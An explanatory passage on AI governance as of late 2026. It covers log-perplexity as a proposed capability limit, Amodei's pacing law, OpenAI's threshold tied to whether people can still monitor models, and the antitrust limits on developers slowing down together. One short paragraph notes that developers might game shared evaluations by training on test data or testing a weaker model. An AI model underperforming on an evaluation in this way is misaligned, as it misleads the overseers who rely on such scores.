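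Pachocki's own essay describes a serious weakness of the score. Reasoning step by step before answering lets a model do much more but does not improve its log-perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, including the reasoning models. Pachocki also proposes using other measurements, which would have to cover everything that happens after pretraining.

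Mowshowitz also doubts how much the fall in log-perplexity explains the jump in mathematical ability, since OpenAI was improving many things at the same time. Even if the link is real, nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. No text is fully predictable, so there is a floor, and progress will slow as models approach it. Pachocki expects ever smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a drop of 0.05 could be harmless at one level and dangerous at the next.

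### Why rivals' scores are hard to compare

A model's score depends on the test text. Code, for example, is usually easier to predict than a novel. If Google and OpenAI each tested their models on their own code, Gemini might get a lower score only because Google's programmers write in a more regular style. The score also depends on the training data, since a model trained on more code should predict code better.

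Developers also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Total over the whole text | 200 | 190 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.274 |

Model A has the better score per token, but model B predicted the text better overall. B's tokens are longer, so each is harder to predict. Bits per byte removes this problem by dividing the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

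Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, acknowledged that its access to OpenAI's test set was a special case and that other developers would probably need bits per byte and new test data. Microsoft's response is the clearest example in these months of one developer copying another's openness, though its ownership stake in OpenAI may partly explain it.

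If developers had the common test data in advance, some might train on it, and the results would no longer show how capable their models were. Developers are usually tempted to exaggerate their scores, but under a limit, a developer that wanted to keep training would benefit from a worse score, which it could get by testing a weaker version of its model. An embedded evaluator could run the test on the actual model and keep the data secret.

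OpenAI took a commercial risk by publishing its scores, because they help competitors judge how advanced it is. Anthropic had not published comparable scores when Mowshowitz wrote. He points out that Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which a newly listed company has to be careful about what it discloses, and that investors might sue if it published a figure that was missing from the prospectus. This explanation will be much less convincing if Anthropic still has not published scores after the quiet period ends.

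The proposal also met technical criticism from Google DeepMind researchers, who pointed out that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This matters less when the score is used to set a safety limit than when it is used to sell a model, because an unreliable model can still be dangerous.

### Objections to the plans for slowing down

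Some critics see an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules written for large developers with many lawyers would keep newcomers out. He adds that Amodei ignores who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic's founders and investors have ties to the groups that would do the evaluating. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argues that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic.

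The worry about ties is reasonable, and a government that licensed evaluators could require them to disclose their funding and could exclude those with conflicts of interest. But a waiting period would also restrict Anthropic, and it would most affect whichever company was using AI most effectively to build AI. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new rules, and states to be free to pass stricter ones. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite, though even a sincere proposal can keep newcomers out.

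Sacks questions Amodei's consistency. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely if they take enough care, and that a careful company can improve the others by example. His position is coherent if both beliefs are true, but he offers little evidence for the first.

The law Amodei proposes would not bind Chinese developers. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Trump had dismissed the idea of pacing, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". To counter this competition, Amodei wants to slow China down as well by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, ending remote access from China to data centres, and preventing the theft and copying of American models.

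The larger the American lead, the more American companies can slow down without losing it. If Chinese developers kept their full speed and each wait delayed an American company by its full length, a six-month lead would be gone after two waits of 90 days or three of 60. Mowshowitz thinks the usable lead is larger than Amodei claims, because catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. Tighter export controls might preserve the lead, but they could also make China less willing to join the international agreement that Amodei wants as the final step.

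Anthropic's scientists and existing models can also keep looking for better methods during the six-week pause in training, and the company can use what they find when training starts in January. The new model might then be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November, which would offset part of the delay. Moving more than a hundred technical employees to safety and security should reduce this effect, but the company has not published how much computing power it still uses for capability research.

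The promises are hard to enforce. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The company could start training early, cut the 14-day wait or return staff to capability work without breaking any law, though customers and employees might object if they found out. OpenAI would also face no legal penalty for exceeding a voluntary limit on perplexity.

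Other critics think the plans are much too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz responds that Amodei has not said whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it.

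### Amodei's law and OpenAI's shared standards

Amodei's second essay sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to:

- assess the risks before training or using a frontier model internally, as well as before releasing it, and disclose serious incidents;
- submit to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with the government able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk;
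- accept embedded evaluators;
- observe the waiting period;
- improve safety and security before training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds.

OpenAI's statement of the same day calls for shared standards that limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people and require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. In his post on the statement, Altman wrote that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and "as human capabilities grow", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

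Both companies want progress past a threshold to depend on safeguards, and both say that a careful developer suffers if others ignore the rules. The statement doesn't mention legislation, but Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Shared standards could therefore be a first step towards a law, or supply the measurements that a law would use.

In practice, the proposals differ mainly in what happens when a developer refuses to comply. Amodei's plan would let the government stop that developer from training or releasing a model. With only shared standards, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to either accept a disadvantage or abandon their own restraint. Google would be an important test because it has a strong market position and has announced no comparable slowdown.

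A law has weaknesses too. Mowshowitz warns that a reluctant company could file the required risk reports without taking them seriously, and that audits achieve little unless somebody can act on them. Amodei's proposal to let the government block models addresses the second problem, but the government would need experts who can judge a frontier model and the confidence to delay a product worth billions of dollars. Companies could also spend months disputing its decision.

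Congress is unlikely to act quickly. Democrats take control in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian report on Amodei's essay, but Trump could veto a bill and has opposed limits on AI development. Developers could agree on common standards sooner, but Amodei warned in his September essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

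## Whether competition law allows developers to slow down together

Six days after Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. American antitrust law gives rival developers a lot of room to exchange warnings and test each other's models, but very little to agree on when to train or release new ones, the kind of cooperation that could end a race.

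### The alleged agreement in Buist v. Anthropic

The plaintiffs filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paid subscribers in the country. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes a subscription worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

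The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They also don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake.

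The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer, and the supportive public replies from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis that day as acceptances. They also cite the July statement in which AI company employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan notes that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

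A court can't infer an agreement just because competitors behave alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that local telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, because each had its own reasons to stay out. Plaintiffs must therefore allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand the companies' emails.

The talks that Lehane confirmed are the strongest evidence here, because they involved direct contact between competitors. But the companies could have discussed testing or security without mentioning speed. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI, and Musk did not say in his one-line reply what his company would do.

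Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver could help either side. The plaintiffs say it shows he knew coordination was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. But someone who asks for permission to make an agreement has usually not made it yet. The companies' behaviour afterwards also weakens the claim, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept releasing models and none of the known pauses depended on a rival pausing.

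Even if the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they must also show that it harmed them. In another case, Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation. The consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Claude's subscribers would similarly need evidence that Claude would have been better without the agreement. They sued within a week of the alleged agreement, which left little time for such harm to occur, although an injunction requires only threatened harm.

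SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November). That ruling does not settle whether the alleged agreement existed, and no decision on that question had been reported by early December.

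### How the Sherman Act judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without examining their effects. Price fixing is the classic example, and the law firm Holland & Knight also lists agreements to restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. Plaintiffs must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and plaintiffs can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

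A restriction can also be lawful because it supports a wider project. An *ancillary restraint* is subordinate to a genuine collaboration and reasonably necessary for it, and courts judge it under the rule of reason. If OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, for example, each may need a promise that the other won't train on its models' answers. A promise to release nothing for six months would not be ancillary, because the testing doesn't require it.

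The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. The developers could reply that customers could still buy as much access to existing models as they wanted. They could add that courts automatically condemn only the kinds of agreement they know well, and have hardly any experience with this kind. But even if that argument succeeded, the court would still judge the agreement under the rule of reason. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), another firm, Vinson & Elkins, considers even the rule of reason a weak basis for defending a slowdown, because an agreement to produce less is near the core of what the law forbids.

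The developers might easily afford the damages. If a slowdown cost each of 30 million subscribers $1 a month for six months, the loss would be $180 million and the tripled award would be $540 million. Plaintiffs could collect that award in full from any one company, but it is only about 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An injunction could matter more, because it would end the slowdown. The Sherman Act also allows prison sentences of up to ten years, though prosecutors mostly seek them for price fixing, bid rigging and similar schemes.

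### The engineers who argued that competition was unsafe

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public.

The Court held that defendants cannot argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that believe competition is dangerous therefore have to take that argument to Congress. The Court also said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

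This is a serious problem for a pacing agreement, because such an agreement is meant to reduce competitive pressure. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the 1978 decision may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

The decision does leave some room for rules that make competition work better. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's point that buyers can't always judge a model's safety could support a common standard, which would let careful developers win those buyers' trust. But the strongest safety argument for slowing down is that loss of control would harm people who never bought the product. That argument is one of the weakest in an antitrust court, because preventing such harm doesn't improve competition.

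### Where the legal risk rises

No court has ruled on these forms of cooperation between AI developers, so the levels of risk in the table are estimates.

| Conduct | Legal risk | Main reason | What developers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of vulnerabilities | Low | Helps each company protect its own products | Members of the Frontier Model Forum do so |
| Joint safety testing | Low | Each company still decides what to release | OpenAI and Anthropic did it in 2025 and later discussed a binding agreement |
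| Common capability thresholds | Moderate to high | A common test can help buyers, but a common stopping point limits products | Each company sets its own |
| Agreed release delays | High | Rivals decide together when customers get a product | None known |
| Agreed limits on training | Highest | Rivals decide together how good their future products can be | None known, though the plaintiffs allege a general slowdown |

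Developers take on more legal risk when they share business plans than when they share information about faults. An analysis on Mondaq treats incident reports, vulnerabilities and defensive techniques as safer to share than release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation. A developer can warn others about a jailbreak, but mentioning a March release date in the warning may be a problem. Joint tests of unreleased models can reveal the same information, so using an outside tester would be safer.

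Common thresholds could be lawful or unlawful under competition law. An agreement to measure perplexity in the same way would set an ordinary technical standard, while an agreement not to train any model beyond a certain score would limit the developers' products. A rule that models with dangerous hacking skills need certain safeguards before release lies between the two, and is easier to defend if each company remains free to meet it as fast as it can.

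Even a reasonable safety standard can hurt competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring. The company and its allies had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with recruits to keep plastic pipes out of the electrical code. A safety threshold that only the largest AI developers could afford to meet would likewise raise the suspicion that it was meant to keep out competitors.

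An agreement to delay releases briefly may be lawful if it serves a narrow purpose. Software companies already agree on when to disclose a flaw so that they can all fix it first. AI developers could probably defend a two-week delay for a similar fix, but not a six-month delay meant to give alignment research time to catch up.

Verification raises a further legal problem. A company can accept an embedded evaluator without any agreement with its rivals, as Holland & Knight points out. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an evaluator makes restraint easier by telling each company how far its rival has got, and that kind of exchange can raise concerns under competition law. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room rates through shared software that used their private data. In 2025, the appeals court that covers California had upheld the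 dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas. An evaluator could instead report only whether each company had kept its promise, but that wouldn't help if the promise itself was illegal.

### How carmakers agreed not to make cleaner cars

A European case shows how ordinary technical meetings can turn into an illegal agreement. Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by spraying it with a liquid called AdBlue. Using more of the liquid removes more nitrogen oxides but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

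Between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers agreed on the size of their AdBlue tanks, how far a car could travel between refills and how much AdBlue they expected cars to use on average. Each then knew that the others would not offer a much cleaner car. In 2021 the European Commission found that the carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had avoided competing to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen, which owns Audi and Porsche, a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

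This was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel. But it did not object to the carmakers agreeing on a standard shape for the tank's filler neck, discussing AdBlue's quality or working together on dosing software. The American Justice Department made a similar accusation in 1969, when it charged carmakers with conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial.

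The European carmaker case is an imperfect comparison because the carmakers agreed to do less for public health, while AI developers say they want to do more for safety. But it weakens the defence that limiting technical progress is different from limiting output. It also suggests a danger in common safety thresholds. If developers agree on which safeguards are sufficient, each can stop there without worrying that a rival will offer something safer. A written minimum that leaves every company free to do better would avoid part of this problem.

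European law can permit an agreement that restricts competition if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, is indispensable for achieving them and leaves enough competition. An agreement between developers to slow progress would struggle to meet the first condition. The EU's antitrust chief has also argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

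### What existing legal protections would cover

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not triple that amount. OpenAI and Google could use the law for a joint laboratory that develops ways to monitor AI agents. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so it would not protect a promise to limit the training of their own models.

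Companies can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. This procedure, called a business review, suits arrangements with clear limits, such as a joint testing programme. The department states only its current intentions, which new leadership could change, and subscribers or state governments could still sue. The process can be quick; during the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer health and safety requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

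In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a policy statement that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical details about cyberattacks, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it. The statement should cover many jailbreak and security warnings, but Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily settle questions about release timing or the pace of development.

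The White House Accord provides no antitrust immunity, even though the president signed it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a scheme did not make it legal. Competitors that meet and agree on standards at the government's invitation can therefore still be sued over what they agree.

### The dispute over an exemption

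Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations might let companies explain their plans to each other, but they would need more than that to make a binding agreement.

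Mondaq reports that current and former officials are sceptical of an exemption from competition law. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered any frontier developer a meeting.

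Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work. They are right about jailbreak reports and joint tests. But their arguments don't help a company that wants to pause and expects its rivals to take its place, because existing law makes it hard for the company to get its rivals to promise to pause too.

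Other critics suspect the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Developers could profit from a slowdown even if AI posed no danger, because they could spend less on training while charging the same prices. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors warns that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

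Several lawyers want clearer guidance instead of an exemption. This was the most common view among the Chamber's experts, who suggested prompt business reviews and advisory opinions. Evan Miller of Vinson & Elkins likewise argues that existing procedures allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Guidance would reassure a company lawyer nervous about sharing an incident report, but it could not legalise an agreement that the Sherman Act forbids, because only Congress can create a new exemption.

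In 2015 Congress passed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information, originally for about ten years. A similar law for AI could set an expiry date, specify which limits companies may agree on and require a government official to attend their meetings. It would still be much more controversial than the 2015 law, because the agreements would restrict what customers could buy.

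The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September, but neither it nor the Federal Trade Commission is publicly known to have issued any by early December. As of 2 December, there were still no new laws, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's republication of an Axios article. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the Antitrust Division, so guidance may depend on his views.

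### What developers could do without an exemption

Whether the law deters an agreement to slow down depends partly on how much the companies fear a disaster. In the earlier two-firm example, if a disaster costs each firm 40, an agreement to hold back raises each firm's payoff from −3 to 5, so a firm should accept it unless the expected legal cost is above 8. If a disaster costs only 10, the agreement raises the payoff from 3 to 5, so an expected legal cost above 2 is enough to deter it. In that case, each firm would also gain by breaking its promise, and courts do not enforce illegal contracts.

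Developers could avoid this problem by persuading Congress to impose a waiting period on all of them. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other, so they would not need an exemption. They can campaign for the law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even by competitors who would benefit from the result.

Developers could do much more under existing law than they do now. Each company could give evaluators full access, announce its own pauses when they begin and publish detailed accounts of incidents. Together, they could set up a permanent system for reporting faults, repeat the 2025 tests and agree on a common way to measure capability. Antitrust law doesn't explain why they have done so little of this. The cost, the fear of revealing trade secrets and the lack of any obligation are more likely reasons.

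No developer is publicly known to have submitted a specific plan to the Justice Department for a business review. A system for exchanging incident reports within three days would be a good first request, because the department could approve it without deciding whether rivals may slow down together.
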